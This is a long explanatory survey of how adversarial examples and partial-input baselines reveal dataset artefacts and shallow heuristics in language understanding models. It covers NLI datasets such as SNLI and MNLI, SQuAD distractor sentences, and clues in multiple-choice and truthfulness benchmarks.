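# Adversarial examples as evidence of dataset artefacts and shallow heuristics in language understanding models

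## What are language understanding tests, and how can a high score mislead?

Researchers measure how well language models understand text using large collections of questions about sentences or short passages, each with an agreed answer. The scores can mislead because a model may find the answer through an accidental clue in the wording, without working out what the text means. Researchers on this problem mostly use the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has written or altered so that a model relying on such a clue answers incorrectly, while a careful reader still answers correctly.

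The sentence "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. If the first sentence becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", the word check still gives yes, because the words are the same, but the right answer is now no. A simple rule like this, which is often right but is not a valid way to do the task, is called a shallow heuristic, or shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses these two sentence pairs to introduce HANS, a challenge set (a collection of adversarial examples aimed at a suspected weakness).

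### Two tasks and three datasets

The example of the judge and the actor comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". Entailment is looser here than in logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. Contradiction also needs a convention, about whether the two sentences refer to the same thing. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if both are about the same boat.

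Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, dealt with the boat problem by having both sentences describe a single photograph. Their dataset, SNLI, takes its premises from existing photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions included an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possible and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as false.

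This produced 570,152 pairs, spread evenly over the three labels. For about a tenth of them, four more workers each chose a label, and the majority among the five votes became the official one. At least three votes agreed in 98% of cases. The labels are therefore good, but the check showed only that a label fitted its pair, not that a reader needs the premise to find it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, later found that a simple classifier can label much of SNLI correctly without the premise.

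MNLI keeps SNLI's procedure but changes the premises. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) thought SNLI's photo captions too plain, since they seldom involve time, belief or possibility. They drew premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, one of 387 workers wrote a sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. This produced 433,000 pairs. The training portion covers only five of the genres, and the test portion has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

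In extractive reading comprehension, a model receives a passage and a question and must pick out the part of the passage that answers the question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the best-known dataset, *SQuAD*, from 536 Wikipedia articles. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest answer to each, which produced 107,785 questions. For example, a paragraph on the weather led to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the answer "gravity". The designers evidently foresaw that models could find answers by matching words, since they told workers to avoid the paragraph's own words and disabled copying and pasting. These measures still left another shortcut, which is to look for the right type of answer. A question that begins with "when" needs a date as its answer, and a paragraph may contain only one or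 two.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models

Most of the older evidence on shallow heuristics concerns fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a network that processes a whole text in both directions at once and turns it into numbers that a small final layer can use to pick a label. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder in two steps. In pre-training, the network learned to predict a selected 15% of the word pieces, most of them hidden, in some 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, the researchers added an output layer and trained the whole network further on labelled examples of one task, such as the training pairs of MNLI.

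BERT reached 86.7% on MNLI. On SQuAD it scored 93.2 on F1, which measures word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. The reported human score was 91.2, but this was probably too low, since it was based on one person's performance, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper on SQuAD's second version, points out. These results are old now, but they were the context in which people began to ask what such scores meant.

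A large language model can be prompted to do a task without being trained on it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a plain-language instruction, either alone ("zero-shot") or with a few dozen solved examples ("few-shot"), and did not change its parameters. One of their reasons was that a large network fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can exploit the dataset's quirks, so its benchmark score may exaggerate its ability. A zero-shot model is given none of the dataset's training examples, so it should not pick up those quirks unless the same regularities are common in its pre-training text.

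That exception could matter a good deal, but high scores from prompted models are not enough to show whether it does. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) prompted current models with a premise, a hypothesis and a request for one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MNLI. RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder from 2019, scored 87.8% after fine-tuning. We cannot tell from these scores whether either model compares meanings or picks up cues, or whether both do the same thing.

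### Why a test from the same source rewards clues

Models are usually tested on a randomly chosen part of a dataset after training on the rest. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same source as the training data. It guards well against memorising. In SNLI, each photo caption occurs in only one portion, and SQuAD is divided by article, so no test paragraph comes from an article used in training. But the portions still share the same instructions, workers and workers' habits. If these create a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data, the pattern will predict it in the test data too, and a model that uses it will get full credit.

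Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the effect with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or looking at the position. All three work well on new pictures with the same layout, so a high score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, making the test out-of-distribution, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

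In SNLI, word overlap can predict the label, as position can elsewhere. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, probably because deleting words from a caption is a quick way to write something true. Since the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis made up only of premise words is an entailment about 96% of the time, in both the training and test portions.

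Individual writers also leave patterns in the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested BERT on examples by writers whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, a science question dataset with 84 writers, accuracy fell by up to 23 points compared with a random split. On MNLI the drop was at most about 5 points and often absent, and it seems to have occurred mostly because some writers' examples were harder. Personal style therefore matters little for MNLI, and the remaining concern is the patterns that the instructions led hundreds of writers to share.

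New test data reveal little about which rule a model uses if people make them in the old way. MNLI's mismatched half is out-of-distribution in genre, yet ESIM, a strong network of the time before BERT, scored 72.1% on it and 72.3% on the matched half. The similar scores may partly reflect real skill at handling unfamiliar genres. But the same pool of workers wrote hypotheses for all ten genres to nearly the same instructions, so a clue that came from the instructions would carry over just as well. Similarly, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) describes a new set of SQuAD questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, collected under almost the original protocol, on which models scored about as well as before. This is good evidence that the models had not simply adapted to the old test questions, but it does not show which rule they use.

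Training also favours the easy rule. It reduces a quantity called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over all examples. In MNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.89 on all 2,419 of these pairs, whatever their meaning. Its average loss on them is about 0.34. Spread over all 392,702 training pairs, that adds about 0.002 to the average loss, whereas a model that guesses evenly among the three labels has an average loss of 1.10. Understanding the overlap pairs perfectly would therefore lower the average loss by at most about 0.002.

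The true incentive is probably even weaker, because in 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A second simple rule about negation can handle those pairs. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that standard optimisation methods also favour simple functions.

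### A clue in the data is not yet a rule in the model

A dataset artefact is a regularity in the data that predicts the label because of how people made the data, not because of the task. Gururangan and colleagues stress that an artefact makes no single example wrong. For example, a description of pets on a couch really does contradict a description of them running through a field. The problem is the mix of examples. A heuristic is something a model does with its input. An artefact gives a model the opportunity to use a heuristic, but showing that the model does so takes separate evidence.

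People have often confused dataset artefacts with shallow heuristics in models. The standard tool for finding artefacts is the partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. If it beats chance, that part contains clues to the correct answer. But a model that gets the full input may not rely on those clues, because it can also use the rest of the input.

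In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model given both sentences uses the premise. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model that saw only hypotheses reached 70% accuracy, compared with 91% for one that saw both sentences. The researchers took test pairs that were likely to contain artefacts and rewrote each premise by hand so that the same hypothesis needed a new label. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which was set in a lush green field. The new premise put the girl on the ox's back in the Sahara, so it entailed the hypothesis. A model that ignored premises would have kept its old answer and labelled the new pair incorrectly.

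The full model labelled between 76% and 90% of the rewritten pairs correctly in five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% in the sixth, from neutral to entailment. The "they don't" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, though the experiment refutes the idea that training on leaky data produces a model that uses only the hypothesis.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. They replaced the premise with one from another random example, so that the right answer was almost always neutral, and counted how often a model dropped its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Some models did so reliably and others did not, depending mostly on the dataset. When GPT-3's prompt contained more solved examples, its test accuracy rose, but it changed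 its answer less often after the swap.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

The term "adversarial example" came from image recognition, where it means something nearly opposite. An attacker adds noise to a picture, too faint for a person to see, and the model changes its answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call this weakness oversensitivity, because the model reacts to a change that preserves the meaning. The equivalent in language is a paraphrase that changes the model's answer.

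Overstability is the reverse, where a model fails to react when the meaning changes. In Jia and Liang's example, an overstable model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same. Their attack on SQuAD exploits this weakness. They change the details of a question, turn the result into a statement with a false answer, and add that statement to the end of the paragraph. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The paragraph still contains the correct answer, John Elway, and people are rarely fooled, but one of the strongest systems of 2017 changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Scores fell steeply for all the systems tested.

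Tests for shallow heuristics mostly look for overstability, because a rule that uses only some features of a text cannot respond to changes in the others, as when the judge and the actor trade places. Shallow heuristics may also cause some oversensitivity, since a paraphrase can remove the words that a matching rule depends on.

A model can be both oversensitive and overstable. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading comprehension dataset, has a separate subset for each weakness. Its baseline models changed their prediction on 16% to 22% of paraphrased questions, and their scores fell further on the overstability subset. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports both weaknesses in automatic essay scoring. Two experienced raters examined samples of the altered essays. They could not follow most of the essays from the overstability tests, but they recommended only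 a slightly lower score for those from the oversensitivity tests, where the text had changed little.

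## What clues do datasets give away, and how are they found?

The usual test of whether a dataset gives away its answers is the partial-input baseline, which hides part of the input that should be needed to solve the task, such as the premise.

### Hiding the premise

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the partial-input method down into four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a model from scratch on the shortened training examples, and tests it on the shortened test examples. Training is essential because an artefact is a pattern across thousands of examples, which a model can learn but a person checking examples one at a time is unlikely to notice. Researchers usually compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most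 common label.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of single words and neighbouring word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched half, against 35.4% for guessing, and 52.3% on the mismatched half, against 35.2%. The clues in MNLI therefore carried over almost completely to genres absent from the training data. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

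Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a small neural network on ten datasets, and on six of them it beat always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MNLI (about 55% against 35%), the only two of the ten for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. For the others, people judged ready-made pairs, or software converted data from another task. On four of those, the network gave the same label every time.

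Two of the converted datasets contained clues to the labels that were specific to each dataset. In one, FN+, software had replaced a word in each premise with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar became a sign of non-entailment. Poliak and colleagues read samples of 50 hypotheses that the network had labelled correctly. Of those labelled entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled not entailed.

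The other dataset, SPR, has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The network scored 86.6% on the hypotheses alone, higher than the best published result for a model that also saw the premises (80.6%). It's hard to call this cheating in the same sense, because a model that has learned that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't has learned something true about the world, even though it hasn't inferred anything from a premise.

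### Finding the words

A partial-input baseline shows that there are clues without showing what they are. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. With three equally common labels, a word spread evenly over them scores log 1, or 0, and a word that occurs only in contradictions scores log 3, or about 1.1.

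Rare words are a problem, because a word that occurs once always has a perfect association with some label. The researchers therefore added 100 to every count before calculating the score. With this correction, a word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, scores only about 0.03, while one that occurs 1,000 times, always in contradictions, scores about 0.93. (Later work replaces PMI with a statistical test.)

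| Label | Telltale words in SNLI | Telltale words in MNLI | Probable strategy of the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, instrument, animal | some, something, sometimes | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many | Add a plausible detail, reason or purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cat | no, never, nothing | Deny the premise, or describe an incompatible activity |

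The five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so fastText's 67% accuracy must come from many different clues.

Phrases can be more revealing than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. In SNLI, hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral 99.7% of the time, those containing "in this picture" are entailments 96.4% of the time, and those containing "video games" are contradictions 85.2% of the time. About a third of SNLI's training pairs contain at least one pattern that goes with a single label more than 80% of the time. At a threshold of 50%, still well above the one-third expected by chance, the figure rises to 96%.

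### Why the workers wrote this way

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the workers used a few quick strategies to produce sentences of the required kind. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, which omits their sex and gives only a minimum number. The neutral hypothesis is that the woman is selling sticks "to help provide for her family", a purpose the premise doesn't mention. The contradiction is that she is not taking money for her sticks.

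The example in SNLI's instructions uses the first two of these strategies. Its true sentence, "There are animals outdoors", replaces the two dogs with animals, omits their number and includes two of the five words most indicative of entailment. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, which is plausible, but they did not test this by giving other workers a different example.

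Some clues come from the captions instead. Most captions describe people doing things they couldn't do while asleep, so "sleeping" contradicts nearly any caption. Three of the ten most frequent giveaway words for contradiction on Poliak and colleagues' list refer to sleep. "Cat" probably became a clue because many of the photographs show dogs.

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. This is probably because annotators often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail and entailments by deleting words from the caption.

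Bowman and colleagues forbade workers to use the same sentence for many different captions, and found only a few cases of this. But workers could still reuse the same idea, and nothing in the task rewarded them for finding a less obvious one.

### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their fastText classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. They tested three strong models of the time, each trained on complete pairs. DAM, a network that aligns the words of the two sentences, scored 92.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones. The other two models had gaps of about 21 points. On matched MNLI, DAM scored 85.3% on easy pairs and 55.8% on hard ones.

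I think the gap in scores between easy and hard pairs supports the paper's conclusion that the models relied heavily on artefacts, but the scores also show that this reliance was not total. The hard pairs are by definition the ones fastText got wrong, so a model that only used the same clues in the same way would score zero on them. DAM got more than two-thirds of them right. Part of the gap may also come from doubtful labels, which are probably more common among the hard pairs.

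Pre-training narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, both now several years old, on the same hard SNLI pairs. BERT scored 80.3% and RoBERTa 82.7%, compared with 90.5% and 91.7% on the whole test set. The researchers also selected a harder set of pairs, in which every telltale pattern points to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on those, compared with 98.9% on pairs in which every pattern points to the right label.

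Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy examples to remove artefacts can create new ones. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. A classifier learns to label hypotheses with "no" as contradictions, which makes the 80 contradictions easy. Once we delete them, "no" never occurs in a contradiction, so a model can use it to rule that label out.

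Deleting easy examples also removes useful ones. The pair of sentences about dogs and animals is easy, but it teaches a model that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance each clue across the labels, for example by training workers to use a wider range of strategies or by having a program flag overused strategies while the workers write.

### What a baseline can miss

Feng and colleagues argue that a dataset may contain artefacts even when a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance. The baseline has only failed to find a pattern in the part of the input it was given, and there may still be a trivial pattern in the combination of the two parts.

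They show this with a doctored version of SNLI. They put one of three code words (A, C or E) into each premise and one of three others (B, D or F) into each hypothesis, and chose them so that the combination gives the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
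| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. If the code words are the only clue, a model given just one sentence can do no better than chance. With both sentences, it can match the pair of code words to a label in the table and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

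Real datasets also have clues that no model can detect from the hypothesis alone, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Feng and colleagues looked for others by giving a BERT classifier the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra word let it solve about 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. For example, children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data, and the classifier correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction when the extra word was "camera".

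Feng and colleagues regard the extra word as useless to a human reader and so attribute the whole gain to artefacts, which seems too strict. In another of their examples, the extra word is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys". A person who knew that much about the photograph might also reasonably guess entailment. The 15% probably includes a little legitimate inference as well as artefacts.

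Researchers still draw the conclusion that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and concludes that the data are robust against simple artefacts and require reasoning over both sentences. But a hypothesis-only test cannot detect clues that involve both sentences. The scores also appear to come from prompted models that were not trained on the hypotheses. Without a premise, an instruction-following model may reasonably answer "neutral" most of the time, and would then score low however many clues the hypotheses contain.

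A model that sees only the answer options can score much higher after training than with prompting alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, only the options from multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, it scored 23% when they prompted it and 41% after they fine-tuned it on such options.

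### What a high baseline score can mean

A correct answer given without seeing the question also needs careful interpretation, particularly now that models can draw on so much knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow heuristic. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and answer that question. Both routes earn the same score, although the second is much closer to what the test was meant to measure.

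*BenchMarker* tries to separate the two by asking one model to guess the hidden question and another to judge whether the guess is right. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) uses models' written reasoning for a similar purpose, and concludes that accuracy from the options alone is not enough to call a dataset or a model flawed.

### Datasets written by language models

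Many datasets now contain text written by language models, which are cheaper and faster than crowd workers. This text can give away the labels more than human writing does. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. They then trained BERT to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. It reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written originals.

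The problem comes from the models repeating phrases, not from poor labels. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote for the training set. To contradict a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, the SNLI worker put them in a living room, and GPT-4 put them in a pool. When the researchers checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

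In the longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) trained another simple classifier on just the ten most informative words in each dataset. It was more than 60% accurate on each of the model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

The clues in hypotheses written by language models partly match those in hypotheses written by people. The hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, well above its 72% on SNLI, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same clues more consistently. Other clues come from the prompt. "Sitting" and "couch" signal contradiction in Mistral's data, and both words appear in the example of a false caption in the instructions. This adds some support to the idea that the example influenced the crowd workers too, although language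 models are known to copy from their prompts and people may do so less.

These three models date from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety. But the general problem has appeared in other datasets. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU, an older benchmark with four options per question. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier, which never receives the question, scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

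### Surface clues in tests of truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a widely used benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. In its original multiple-choice version, a model could often find the right answer by looking for the odd one out. In 2025 its makers released a new version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited the new version using six features of the answers: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words such as "probably", the number of words, their average length and how varied they are. From these alone, a simple statistical classifier distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct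 answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.715, where chance is 0.5.

Negation is the main clue. The word "no" occurs in 195 of the 790 correct answers and 49 of the incorrect ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly natural, because the truth about a misconception is often that nothing happens. But a model that has merely learned to prefer negative answers would still get an inflated truthfulness score.

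The same six features gave very different results on other datasets:

| Dataset | What it tests | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MNLI | NLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | NLI | 0.591 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |

The leak in HaluEval QA comes mostly from length. Its invented answers, which a language model wrote, average 11.2 words, while its correct ones average 2.3. The low figure for SNLI is not reassuring, because fastText can predict many of the dataset's labels from the hypotheses alone. The audit's six features can't represent clues such as "sleeping" or "outdoors", so it can show that a dataset leaks but can't rule a leak out. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing Feng and colleagues.

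Audit-Prune, a proposed method for cleaning datasets, repeatedly removes the question whose two answers best fit the classifier's pattern, refits the classifier, and stops when the AUC falls to a chosen limit. It then puts back any question that doesn't push the AUC above the limit. On TruthfulQA, this left 476 of the 790 questions and cut the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The losses were uneven across topics, and only one of ten politics questions remained.

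To test whether the cleaning matters, the researchers trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers from the internal representations of fairly small language models. They tested them on 131 new questions in which the false answers were longer and contained the negations and hedges. Five of the nine did significantly better when trained on the cleaned data than on the full set. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than a coin toss. On 131 ordinary questions, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine. Cleaning therefore made some classifiers rely less on the clues, but there is little sign that it made them better at recognising the truth. The experiment also didn't measure how far the clues have raised large models' published TruthfulQA scores.

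Deleting questions from a dataset does not always remove its clues. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and GoldenSwag is a version filtered partly to make the questions harder to answer from the options alone. Yet a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained to answer from only the options scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found that filtering a dataset against one model can leave clues that another model can use. He tested 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options, in eight random orders, and discarded every question it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored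 51.5% on the same questions when it was also given only the options.

GPT-5.6 probably chose the options that sounded like real law. Surface clues like those in TruthfulQA are a less likely explanation, since choosing the longest option gets only 27.8% on the full set. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option has "various" in place of "minor", which is not how the law is worded. Telling the two apart takes some legal knowledge, but not the ability to apply the law to a question. Stronger models have more of this knowledge, so a filter built with one model gives little protection against a stronger one. Fourteen of the eighteen models that Ovcharov tested stayed within about three points of chance after he corrected for their tendency to favour certain answer positions, but GPT-5.6 exceeded chance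 by 26.5 points.

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the answer options. In their method, a model answers the question in its own words, and a second model checks whether that answer matches the reference. This eliminates any clues in the options, but the question can still contain clues.

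## How do altered inputs show that models use those clues?

To test whether a model uses a dataset's clues, researchers alter the input so that a clue points to one answer and the meaning to another. For such a test, Jia and Liang require that a person still judge the listed answer correct and that the altered example stay close to the original. The first condition is hard to meet because changing even one word can change a sentence's meaning. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2019, so their scores are old, but researchers still use the same designs.

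### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang's method for planting false leads in SQuAD paragraphs, AddSent, builds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works like this:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
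2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with its own stock fake. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software doesn't recognise as a named entity, and the fake for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
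4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

AddSent then tests each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang used only four of these models while developing the method, and the other twelve still lost 37 F1 points on average.

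People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this comparison is unfair to them because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five results, and people make occasional slips unrelated to the added sentence. If a group of workers slips on 4% of questions, the chance of at least one slip in five attempts is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. The models don't make such random slips, since they give the same answer each time they get the same input.

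Jia and Liang therefore ran a second version, AddOneSent, which adds one approved sentence chosen at random, so people and models each get one attempt at each question. Human F1 was 89.2, only 3.4 points lower than on the original paragraphs. The sixteen models averaged 46.6, a drop of almost 29 points.

The wrong answers also came from different places. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models had answered correctly before AddSent and incorrectly after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the model took its new answer from the added sentence. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors were probably ordinary mistakes. The added sentences themselves were sound: in a check of 100 failures by one model, only one could pass as a real answer to the question. (The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".)

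Two patterns in the results suggest that the models were matching words. They were more likely to answer correctly despite the distractor when the paragraph repeated a phrase from the question exactly. For an ensemble of BiDAF networks, a strong system of the time, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared a four-word sequence with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong after the distractor was added. The ensemble also did better on short questions. AddSent may change only a word or two of a question, so a distractor based on a long question still matches it closely.

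Another of Jia and Liang's methods, AddAny, adds ten words of gibberish, which a search program selects to make one particular model answer wrongly. When the program could use words from the question, the average F1 of the four main models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When it could use only common English words, without drawing on the question, F1 still fell to 46.1, so word matching was not the models' only weakness.

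Gibberish is weaker evidence of a shared heuristic, however, because its effect depends heavily on which model it was selected against. A single BiDAF network scored 4.8 on gibberish selected against it, but 57.1 on gibberish selected against a different network, Match-LSTM. On AddSent's grammatical sentences, it scored 34.3 when they were selected against it and 40.3 when they were selected against Match-LSTM. The grammatical distractors seem to exploit a heuristic the models share, whereas much of the gibberish exploits quirks of one network.

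Distractors still mislead later encoders, but less often. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, fine-tuned ELECTRA-base, a fairly small encoder from 2020, on SQuAD. It answered 85.5% of ordinary questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions exactly right. Training on distractors raises scores on questions like AddSent's, although Jia and Liang found that the gain can depend on where the distractor appears and which fake answer it contains.

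### Edits to sentence pairs

Adding a sentence to an NLI example may change whether the premise entails the hypothesis. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) avoided this by adding tautologies, statements that are always true. A premise or hypothesis with a tautology added is true in exactly the same situations as before, so the correct label stays the same.

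In "Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference" (2018), Naik and colleagues read 100 errors that a leading model had made on MNLI to decide what to test. They attributed 29% to word overlap, where the model took shared words as a sign of entailment or a lack of them as a sign of neutrality, and 13% to negations such as "no" and "not". They then built "stress tests" by automatically altering MNLI pairs, and ran six models on them. Random guessing would score about 33%.

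| Alteration | Example | Average accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The country's history has been turbulent" | 70.5% |
| Tautology after the hypothesis | "… and true is true" | 53.3% |
| Tautology containing a negation after the hypothesis | "… and false is not true" | 47.2% |
| Five tautologies after the premise | "… and true is true", five times | 52.8% |
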